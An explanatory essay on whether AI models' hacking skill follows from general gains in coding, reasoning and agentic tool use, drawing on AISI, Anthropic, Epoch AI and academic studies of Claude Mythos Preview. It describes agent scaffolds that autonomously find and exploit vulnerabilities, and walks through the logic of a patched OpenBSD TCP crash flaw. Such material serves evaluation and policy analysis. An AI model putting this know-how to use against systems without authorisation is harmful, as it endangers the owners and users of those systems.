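# Why gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tool use carry over into offensive cyber capability

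## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access or control without permission. General-purpose AI models, which also summarise documents and write software, have quickly gained much of this ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked their hacking skill since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks, while a model it tested in April 2026 could find and exploit flaws on its own, work that would take human professionals days.

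That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, the American company Anthropic, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the company kept it from general release largely because of these skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gives Anthropic's account of where the skills came from. It says the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have them, and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It adds that these improvements make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If this account is right, a company that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

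The word "explicitly" limits Anthropic's denial to training aimed at these skills. It leaves open the possibility that the training data included security material, or that some of the coding exercises involved security bugs. One news summary, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, restated this as the much stronger claim that Anthropic "didn't train" the model "on security-related tasks". Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but this is too broad for an outsider to check either version.

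### How a model acquires a skill

A general-purpose model is a large network of numerical connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages, two of which matter here.

In pretraining, developers train the model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from across the internet. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict this material, not a set of skills that someone chose. It learns programming because the internet contains a great deal of code. The internet also contains decades of public writing about security flaws. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer to test models on previously unknown flaws, partly because a model that reproduces a known one may just be remembering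 the solution.

Developers then refine the model in post-training. They can continue training it on a chosen dataset, such as a large set of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones as the model attempts tasks. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model can therefore practise on huge numbers of problems without a human grader, and training strengthens whatever approach worked.

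Hacking would also suit this method well, because software can often check whether an attempted break-in succeeded. To train a model explicitly for hacking, a developer could collect vulnerable programs, let the model attack them and reward the attacks that work. Anthropic's statement most naturally means that it did not do this for the skills in question.

Training is no longer the only source of improvement. Recent models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they can write more. Testers therefore set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write while working on one task. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A larger budget can make the same model look far more capable.

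### Agents and scaffolds

A model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple setup. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code to identify possible flaws, then runs the program to test them, adding debugging tools as needed. It finishes by reporting that there is no bug or by describing one and demonstrating it. To spread the search, the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely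 it was to contain interesting bugs, and started separate agents on the most promising files. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and significant enough to pursue.

Little in this arrangement is specific to hacking except the request itself. The arrangement also means that a test score never measures the model alone, because a different scaffold or a larger token budget can change it.

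### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, taking over a network

"Hacking" covers several kinds of work, and a model may be much better at one than at another.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Vulnerability discovery means finding such a flaw, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working way to take unauthorized actions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating the two. Its example is a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. Discovery here is spotting the faulty lines in a large body of code, while exploit development is working out inputs that corrupt the memory precisely enough to crash the program or, worse, run the attacker's own instructions.

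A vulnerability can be much harder to exploit than to find. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The code used one number to mark empty positions, and a sufficiently unusual video could push a counter up to that number. The program then treated an empty position as a real one and wrote outside its memory. Human reviewers and automated testing had both missed the flaw, yet Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. Modern systems also have defences that force exploit writers to chain several flaws together. For example, an operating system may shuffle where its code and data sit in memory, so that an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know what he is overwriting until another flaw lets him read the layout.

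A zero-day is a previously unknown vulnerability, so an attacker has to both find and exploit it. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch that many machines have yet to install. An attacker doesn't have to discover an N-day, and the patch, if there is one, shows where the flaw is.

Multi-step network intrusion requires different skills: keeping track of a long plan, noticing which of many small findings matter, and recovering when a route is closed. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with the former US officials Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, breaks an operation into five stages that go back to a 2016 talk by Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency: reconnaissance, initial access, persistence (staying inside without detection), lateral movement from one machine to the next, and the effect, such as copying out data. An intruder may not need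 a new vulnerability for some of these stages, because a stolen password can be enough.

### How testers measure it

A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string to prove it. AISI grades its tasks from technical non-expert to expert, and notes that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack of many steps, are meant to fill that gap. The one that appears most often in the evidence is AISI's The Last Ones, a corporate network in which the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, as a chain that includes reconnaissance, the theft of login credentials, lateral movement and reverse engineering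 (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours, and it gives agents up to 100 million tokens. AISI counts the steps completed, so an agent that stalls halfway still gets a partial score.

AISI notes that the ranges are easier than real targets because they have no active defenders, lack security tools that companies often have, and do not penalize an agent for actions that would set off alarms. A success therefore shows that an agent can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a foothold inside. Failures also need careful interpretation. An early version of Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

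A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, which puts tasks of very different kinds on one scale. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives each of its narrower tasks a completion time, by timing human experts for over a third of them and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on all the tasks and uses their success rates to calculate the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

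The 16 minutes refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may take more or less time. The model will also complete some much longer tasks, but not reliably, so its horizon is longer at 50% success than at 80%. The figure holds only for tasks like those in the test, and AISI calls such horizons inexact predictors because models struggle with some things that people do quickly. Estimates of long horizons are less reliable because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, which AISI describes as "a skillset related to cyber, but broader". The cyber and software engineering trends can therefore be compared.

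### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that hacking skill "comes from" general ability, they may mean any of the following.

- **The correlation claim:** models that are better at coding and reasoning are also better at hacking.
- **The sufficiency claim:** general training alone, without training aimed at security, produces strong hacking skill.
- **The inseparability claim:** hacking skill cannot be removed from a model without harming its ordinary coding skill.

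Anthropic's statement is a sufficiency claim about one model. People often cite it as if it established inseparability, and often defend it with evidence of correlation.

Coding and hacking scores can be correlated even if coding gains alone are not sufficient to improve hacking. A developer might train each new model on more coding problems and more capture-the-flag exercises than the last. Both scores would rise together, but without the exercises the hacking scores might have stayed flat. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the models learned to hack from the exercises or as a by-product of learning to code.

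Sufficiency can hold without inseparability, too. Suppose that a model with only general training becomes able to write exploits, and that the ability turns out to rest on a fairly narrow body of knowledge about memory defences and the tricks that have defeated them. The developer then uses some further training step to make the model lose that knowledge. If it now fails at exploits and writes ordinary software as well as before, general training was sufficient to produce the skill and the skill was still separable. (The reverse combination is also possible: a developer might have to teach hacking deliberately and then find it too entangled with everything else to take out.)

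Both of the stronger claims can be true to different degrees. A developer might remove the skill but leave the model writing slightly worse code, and whether that counts as "harm" depends on how much worse. The answers may also differ by task. Spotting a buffer overflow is close to ordinary code review, so general training could well be enough for it, even if writing reliable exploits required more than that.

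These differences matter for any cyber-specific restriction, meaning a measure intended to limit hacking without limiting a model's other uses. If only the correlation claim were true, the simplest restriction would be to leave out security training. Developers could keep improving their coding models, and governments could ask them for an assurance that they had left that training out.

If the sufficiency claim is true, that assurance means very little. Every developer that pursues strong coding agents will also produce strong hacking agents, even if it has no interest in security, and one company's caution will help only until another company catches up. Restrictions must then apply to the finished model or to access to it.

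If the inseparability claim also holds, developers have even fewer options, because removing the cyber skill from a finished model would damage its other abilities. They can still leave the skill in place and limit its use. One way is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those judged dangerous. Another is trusted access, which gives verified users such as defenders capabilities that the public does not get. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows that such measures can work without separability. When its classifiers detect cyber use, they hand the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. These measures work only while the developer controls the model, so inseparability matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *International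 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models after release.

### Who asserts it, and who doubts what

Anthropic is the main source of the general claim. Buchanan, who advises the company, stated it more broadly when he told ChinaTalk that Mythos Preview is "a general-purpose system that happens to be good at cyber".

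In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis questions how much is new. He thinks Mythos lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, but that the leading cyber powers have probably had similar capabilities for years. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion" in a post that NewsX reproduced. According to *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, he argues that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

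Neither objection is about where the skill comes from. Lewis is comparing the model with government hackers. LeCun's point, if it is correct, may even support the sufficiency claim, since hacking skill that appears in small, cheap, general models is hard to attribute to one company's special training. He was replying to AISLE, a security startup that claims even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI takes that as evidence that earlier models were already good at discovery. It considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is on a fixed budget, because spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, but Epoch AI did find a clear jump in exploit development.

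## What hacking shares with ordinary software work

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. That explanation is plausible if people who look for vulnerabilities mostly do what programmers do when they fix bugs, because a model that gets better at fixing bugs should then get better at finding vulnerabilities too.

### The two jobs, step by step

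| Step | Hunting for a vulnerability | Debugging or reviewing code |
|---|---|---|
| Read unfamiliar code | Work out what the program does and where outside data enters it | Work out what the program does and which part could cause the fault |
| Infer what the author assumed | Ask what must be true for the code to be safe | Ask what must be true for the code to be correct |
| Guess an input | Look for one that makes the assumption false | Look for one that reproduces the fault, or an unusual case that the tests omit |
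| Run the program | Try the input and watch what happens | Do the same |
| Read the failure | Decide whether a crash or odd output confirms the guess | Decide whether the error message fits the suspected cause |
| Revise | Change the input or drop the idea | Change the explanation or the fix |

There is good evidence from human experts that reverse engineers and software developers read code in similar ways. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), 16 reverse engineers retraced a recent job while an interviewer watched. They began with an overview of the program, scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran small experiments to answer specific questions. The answers raised new questions, so they went back to scanning. Earlier research had found that software developers also make guesses about unfamiliar code and test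 them, using familiar patterns as clues. The two groups overlapped most in their experiments. Both step through a program in a debugger, for example, or read a short passage line by line.

The main difference was the overview. A developer fixing a bug usually knows roughly where to look and can consult documentation or the original author. The reverse engineers had neither advantage and often worked without the source code, so they relied on obscure clues such as traces left by the compiler. A model searching open-source software has an easier task because it can read the names and comments that the reverse engineers lacked.

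Code contains plenty of evidence of what its author assumed. For example, a pointer is a stored memory address, and a null pointer is one that doesn't refer to anything. A programmer who checks that a pointer isn't null before using it evidently thought it might be. If the programmer later uses the same pointer without a check, either the first check was unnecessary or the later code has a bug.

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built an auditing tool, Creed, on this idea. Creed prompts a language model to say what a function does, what its developer must have believed, whether each belief is reasonable, and when it would fail. In one example, a sign-in function returns the same error for an unknown email address and for a wrong password, presumably so that strangers can't find out who has an account. But the function scrambles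 the password for comparison, which is slow, only when the account exists, so a stranger can find out by timing the reply. Another function cancels a payment after checking that it belongs to the right site, but not that it belongs to the user. Neither function crashes, and to see what is wrong, a reader has to understand what sign-in and payments are for, as a good code reviewer must.

The tool Creed correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities across ten programming languages. It produced about eight reports for every vulnerability it matched, although Liu and Böhme thought many of the extra reports were plausible. Creed received the function that contained each flaw, so the result measures inference but not the search for vulnerable code.

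The remaining steps form a cycle that software engineers have described for decades. *Scientific debugging*, a method that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller formalised, consists of a hypothesis about the cause of a bug, a prediction, an experiment, an observation and a conclusion. According to *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), even developers with no training in debugging roughly follow it. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) describes language models following it too. They form hypotheses from buggy code and error messages, propose debugger commands or code changes to test them, and interpret the results. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes human vulnerability analysts working in nearly the same way. They form a hypothesis, follow it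 through the program, and abandon it when the program behaves differently than they expected.

Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, studied 12 professional developers working on 17 tasks. The developers often worked from explanations too vague to test, and learned just enough about the system to make the fix. This was enough because they started with a visible fault and could stop once it was gone. A vulnerability hunter starts with a program that seems to work and may contain nothing worth finding. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) reports that developers often got stuck because they had no correct hypothesis or only an imprecise one. Vulnerability hunters need the same ability to form good hypotheses, and need it more because they have no symptom to start from.

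The closest comparison of the two groups comes from interviews with white-hat hackers, who look for flaws with permission, and ordinary software testers. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) found that experts and non-experts used the same process but differed in the variety of their security experience. He considers that experience essential.

This supports only half of Anthropic's explanation. If the process is the same, practice at ordinary programming should improve it, but the experience has to come from somewhere else, most obviously the security writing in the model's pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". A model that has had no security exercises is therefore like a programmer who has read thousands of bug reports but may never have tried to exploit a bug.

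### How little the scaffold adds

A scaffold could supply the missing expertise, for example by giving the model a checklist of common flaws or a plan of attack. Anthropic's scaffold has a container, a one-paragraph request, file ranking and a final check, but no such checklist or plan.

The ranking comes closest to being a security tool. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that handles logins or interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. A team looking for ordinary bugs might start with the most complicated files instead. But the model assigns the ratings, so it must already have whatever security knowledge they require. The checking agent also relies on knowledge the model already has. It removes reports that are technically correct but affect almost nobody, much as the maintainers of any large project sort the bug reports they receive.

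When the researchers also wanted exploits, they added little more than a sentence asking for them and explained that exploits would help them submit the most severe bugs first. Anthropic says the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human steering.

The scaffold does add repetition. The researchers ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, for a total of under $20,000. These runs produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. A model that rarely succeeds can still find many flaws over many runs, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the model's skill in a single attempt.

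Since the scaffold contributes so little expertise, the rest must come from the model. That expertise could still be specific to hacking, because a model that had learned a lot about hacking would need no more help from its scaffold than one that reasons from general principles.

### A 27-year-old flaw, inference by inference

The most serious OpenBSD flaw, since patched, let attackers remotely crash machines running the operating system. It was in code from 1998 for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet.

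TCP numbers the bytes that one computer sends to another, and the receiver acknowledges the bytes that arrive. With selective acknowledgement, the receiver can report separate stretches, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender knows bytes 11 to 14 are missing. OpenBSD keeps these gaps in a linked list, where each record points to the next. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list, shrinks or deletes the gaps that the acknowledgement fills, and adds a gap at the end if it reveals a new one.

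Before it changes the list, the code checks that the end of the acknowledged stretch falls within the range of bytes currently in use, but it doesn't check the start. Ordinary code review can catch this, since a careful reviewer who sees a check on one end of a range looks for a check on the other. The same reviewer might well let it pass, because the omission is usually harmless. Acknowledging bytes −5 to 10, for example, has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

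Suppose one acknowledgement deletes the only gap record in the list and also makes the code add a new one. The code then tries to attach the new record to one that no longer exists, writes through a null pointer, and crashes the machine. Programmers learn early to ask what happens when a list becomes empty, because this case causes many everyday bugs.

An acknowledgement deletes the gap only if it starts at or before the gap's beginning. It adds a new gap only if it starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the existing gap. No number seems to satisfy both conditions, so a reviewer who got this far would have good reason to stop. Working this out takes the same kind of logic that programmers use to decide whether a piece of code can ever run.

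**Wrap-around in signed arithmetic.** TCP's byte numbers are 32 bits long and return to zero after the largest value, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are less than half the circle apart, as genuine ones always are, but numbers too far apart can give contradictory results. On a clock face, 9 is five hours after 4 but also five hours before 2. If the gap began at 2 and the highest acknowledged byte were 4, an acknowledgement starting at 9 would satisfy both conditions. Programmers meet the same arithmetic in counters and timers that fail after running for a long time.

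Finding this bug requires connecting two flaws. The missing check lets in a number from the far side of the circle, and that number makes the null pointer reachable. Viewed separately, the missing check looks harmless and the null pointer looks unreachable, so the finder has to remember a detail he had good reason to dismiss and see that it matters somewhere else. Debugging often requires this too, when two pieces of code that work on their own fail together.

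The only inference here specific to security is that the other computer may be sending false data on purpose. A developer worried only about accidents could leave this code alone, because accidents don't produce such numbers, but one who expects an attacker has to fix it. Asking a model to find a security vulnerability may be enough to make it consider attackers as well as accidents.

The example favours Anthropic's explanation more than most examples would. The flaw only crashes the machine, so the finder didn't need the specialised techniques for taking control of one. Carlini and colleagues also explain the logic of the flaw but don't trace the model's reasoning, so the model may have found it with more experiment and less deduction than their explanation suggests.

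### Feedback that no person has to give

A programmer who changes some code can run the test suite and learn within minutes whether the fix works. An agent that suspects a memory flaw can test for it just as quickly by running the program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In both cases a wrong guess wastes little time, and the error message helps with the next guess.

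This feedback is also very reliable. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. The team focused on memory flaws partly because these are easy to verify.

An attempt to take control of a machine can be just as easy to check. Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and describing two of Mythos Preview's exploits for patched Linux flaws. Running the exploits gave full control of the machine, so they were very confident that the exploits worked, but they were less confident that they had understood them correctly. An agent working by trial and error can likewise succeed before anyone can fully explain why the attack works.

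This gives the sufficiency claim a plausible mechanism. Reinforcement learning on code gives a model a lot of practice at trying something, reading the error and trying again, even if none of the exercises involve security. If that habit carries over to working with a memory checker, the model gets better at finding vulnerabilities without anyone intending it.

But automatic feedback can confirm a flaw only if the agent thinks to test for it. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Little CMS, a colour management library. The library stores an image's number of colour channels in two places, and the two numbers must match. One function appears to guarantee that they do, but it skips the comparison for a special "any colour" setting. An agent read the code, judged it safe, and so had no reason to test it.

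Code-Augur makes the agent write such assumptions into the program as assertions, lines of code that raise an alarm if a condition is false. A fuzzer, a tool that runs the program on huge numbers of varied inputs, then tries to set off the alarms. Each alarm reveals either a vulnerability or a mistake in the agent's understanding, which the agent then corrects. Luo and colleagues found 34% to 370% more bugs this way than two leading agent systems did. Code-Augur also gives the agent a description of likely threats, so better feedback may not explain the whole gain. Still, assertions and fuzzers are standard software testing tools, and they helped here without the model learning any new hacking technique.

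Logic flaws are harder to verify because a program can, for example, let the wrong person log in without crashing. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does, but they acknowledge that they can't verify the logic flaws it finds nearly as well as bugs that cause crashes. Programmers have the same difficulty when a program passes its tests but still does something the customer didn't want.

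### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Breaking into a network takes many successes in a row, while finding one flaw may take one lucky guess. An attack on AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. If an agent has the same chance of succeeding at each step, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attempt, then its chance of completing the attack is its chance at one step raised to the 32nd power.

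An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete the chain about 19% of the time. At 98% it would finish about 52% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. The improvement from 95% to 99% would look minor on a test of single steps, but it would turn an agent that usually fails the full chain into one that usually completes it.

The effect on task length is just as large. The longest chain that an agent could complete at least half the time would grow from 13 steps at 95% per-step reliability to 34 at 98% and 68 at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. This holds for any long task, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes in long programming jobs should also get further in a network attack, provided the gain in reliability carries over.

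Real agents can also recover from mistakes. The table shows how the chance of completing all 32 steps changes if the agent notices and fixes some of its mistakes.

| Success at first try, per step | No recovery | Repairs half of its failures | Repairs four in five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 98% | 52% | 72% | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 94% |

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and repairs four in five of its failures does as well as an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and repairs none. Debugging consists largely of noticing and repairing failures, so getting better at this is one of the most likely ways coding practice helps with hacking.

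The arithmetic is only an illustration, because the steps in a real attack differ in difficulty and their failures are related. An agent that fails because it doesn't know a technique will probably fail again when it retries. If it can't complete one essential step, it can't complete the chain, however good it is at the other 31. Once it learns the missing technique, its score may jump. A sudden rise can therefore come from a small general gain in reliability or from one new piece of specialised knowledge, and the score for the full chain doesn't show which.

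### What fixing bugs does not teach

The shortage of security experts suggests that programming skill alone is not enough for hacking. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), a study of 12 offensive security professionals, describes a chronic lack of people who can do this work. Pay and interest may explain some of the shortage, but parts of the job also have no close counterpart in ordinary software work.

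Exploit development requires knowledge of attack techniques and the defences they must overcome. In one well-known family of techniques, the attacker rearranges fragments of code already in the machine's memory instead of supplying new code. Someone who writes accounting software never needs to know this. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" of combining known techniques, and point out that most human attackers don't invent new ones. A model can learn these techniques from public text. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

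Knowing the techniques doesn't guarantee success. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that an attacker could trigger remotely. But even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

Stealth has less in common with programming. A programmer, or a hacker attacking a program in a container, can keep trying things until one works, but an intruder's failed attempts may set off an alarm and get him caught. The intruder also gets poor feedback, because he usually can't see whether the defenders have noticed him.

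An intruder also has to learn which of the target's machines holds the valuable data, who has access to it, and what normal activity looks like. Programmers working on an unfamiliar system need local knowledge too, but they can ask for it. Li and Coblenz found that developers relied on co-workers and on the code's recorded history more than earlier research had suggested. An attacker has to piece this knowledge together from whatever they can access.

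Finally, an attacker needs operational judgement to decide whether a route is worth the risk of detection, whether to use a valuable exploit now or save it, and when to stop. Engineers who work on live systems also weigh risks, but they don't usually face an opponent who responds to what they do. Test suites and memory checkers can't grade these decisions, so the training that improves coding has no obvious way to improve them.

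The overlap is therefore greatest in vulnerability discovery, smaller in exploit development, and smallest in a long intrusion against active defenders. In all three, the similarity between the tasks shows only that transfer is plausible. The steps of hacking and debugging were just as similar in 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks, and many human programmers have never written an exploit despite that similarity. A model's way of working also doesn't show where it learned to hack, because a model that had practised on thousands of hacking exercises would read code, test guesses and revise them too.

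## Comparisons across models: do coding and hacking scores rise together?

AI models that program better generally also hack better, as we would expect if practice at programming carries over into hacking. But newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so almost any two of their skills would rise together. Testing for a specific link between coding and hacking therefore requires controlling for this general improvement.

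### How fast each skill is growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024 and an 80% success rate. It calculated the same measure from METR's software engineering data and got 4.2 months. Leaving any one model out of the hacking data gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two rates are too close to distinguish with this data.

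A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found a slightly slower rate. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes its design in *Import AI 452*. Lyptus used seven hacking benchmarks and built a set of 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated how long each task takes a person. The study tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both 2026).

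| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus, from Clark | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
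| Lyptus, from Clark | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted, but AISI's tasks are too easy to show how much better. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. AISI has no task that takes a person longer than 12 hours, so it can't tell where either model would start to fail.

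The growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated that hacking horizons doubled about every 5 months and that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on 6-minute tasks. Lyptus, which formed as a result of his work (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*), found that the best models of February 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks of just over 3 hours.

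Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings. At Peters's own rate that would have taken 25 months, but only about eight months separate the two sets of models. Most of the difference probably comes from the method. Peters agreed with a reader that the human times for one of his main benchmarks weren't comparable with other completion times, and that this could help explain why his horizons were so much lower than METR's for software. The token budget also has a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a fivefold increase raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. So a model isn't necessarily better at coding than at hacking just because one study gives it a horizon of hours and another a horizon of minutes.

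### Why matching trends prove little

Suppose that hacking tasks double in length every 4.7 months and software tasks every 4.2 months. Let H and S be the two lengths after t months. Then:

log₂ H = a + t/4.7

log₂ S = b + t/4.2

Here a and b depend only on the starting lengths. Both logarithms rise in a straight line over time, so each is also a straight-line function of the other:

log₂ H = c + 0.89 × log₂ S

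The correlation between the two logarithms is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if the doubling times were 3 months and 30 years. The logarithms of the balances in two strangers' savings accounts with different fixed interest rates are also perfectly correlated, although neither balance affects the other.

Real scores don't lie exactly on a line, but a strong trend still produces a high correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different tests rank the same models. Its measure is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a maths test. Epoch AI cautions that models far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. METR's software horizons, for example, run from a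 2019 version of GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 from 2025, and anyone would expect the later model to be better at hacking, whether or not coding skill carries over. A correlation of about 0.7 between coding and hacking would therefore be ordinary for tests in two different categories.

Similar doubling times are slightly better evidence than a high correlation, because unrelated skills could grow at very different speeds. But the similarity is recent. If AISI had compared its November estimate of 8 months with the same 4.2 months for software, hacking would have seemed to improve about half as fast as software skills. Similar speeds could also have different causes, since larger training runs and longer reasoning could raise both skills, or developers could be working on both at once.

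Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* raises this last possibility for benchmarks in general. Companies may work hard to improve each new model in many domains, with the work in one domain fairly independent of the work in the others. For example, a developer might add both coding problems and capture-the-flag exercises.

Some of the correlation may also come from the tests. In NL2Bash, one of the benchmarks in the Lyptus study, a model has to turn plain English instructions into commands typed at a computer's command line. People do this in hacking, but also in ordinary programming and system administration. A model that gets better at programming will do better on such a test almost by definition, whether or not it can break into computer systems.

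### Comparing a model with its own general score

A better test is whether a model hacks better or worse than its general ability predicts. One plots many models' hacking scores against their general scores, fits a line, and looks at how far each model is from it:

hacking score = a + b × general score + residual

The residual is the part of the hacking score that the general score doesn't explain. Progress that makes a model better at everything moves it along the line without changing its residual. A model would lie above the line if it had practised hacking much more than its rivals, or below it if it knew unusually little about security.

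Epoch AI has built most of what this test needs. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks into one general score as of June 2026. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model with general ability G:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G − d)))

The number d is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and k is how sharply scores rise around that point. Because the calculation includes difficulty, models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale.

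Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, all on the scale of the general index. A model's residual in mathematics is therefore its mathematics score minus its general score. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall has a residual of +5, because it does mathematics as well as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The cyber residual works the same way, except that the cyber index includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

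GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allows a rough estimate, in months, of the gap between a model's hacking ability and its general capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In separate hacking tests by AISI, it matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges, which test longer attacks. GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months ahead of its general level on narrow hacking tasks and about one month behind it on long attacks.

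Both gaps are small, given that each institute could only match GLM-5.2 to the nearest existing model. The result fits the correlation claim, and GLM-5.2's developer has no connection to Anthropic. But the result covers only one model, and the two institutes used different tests and comparison models.

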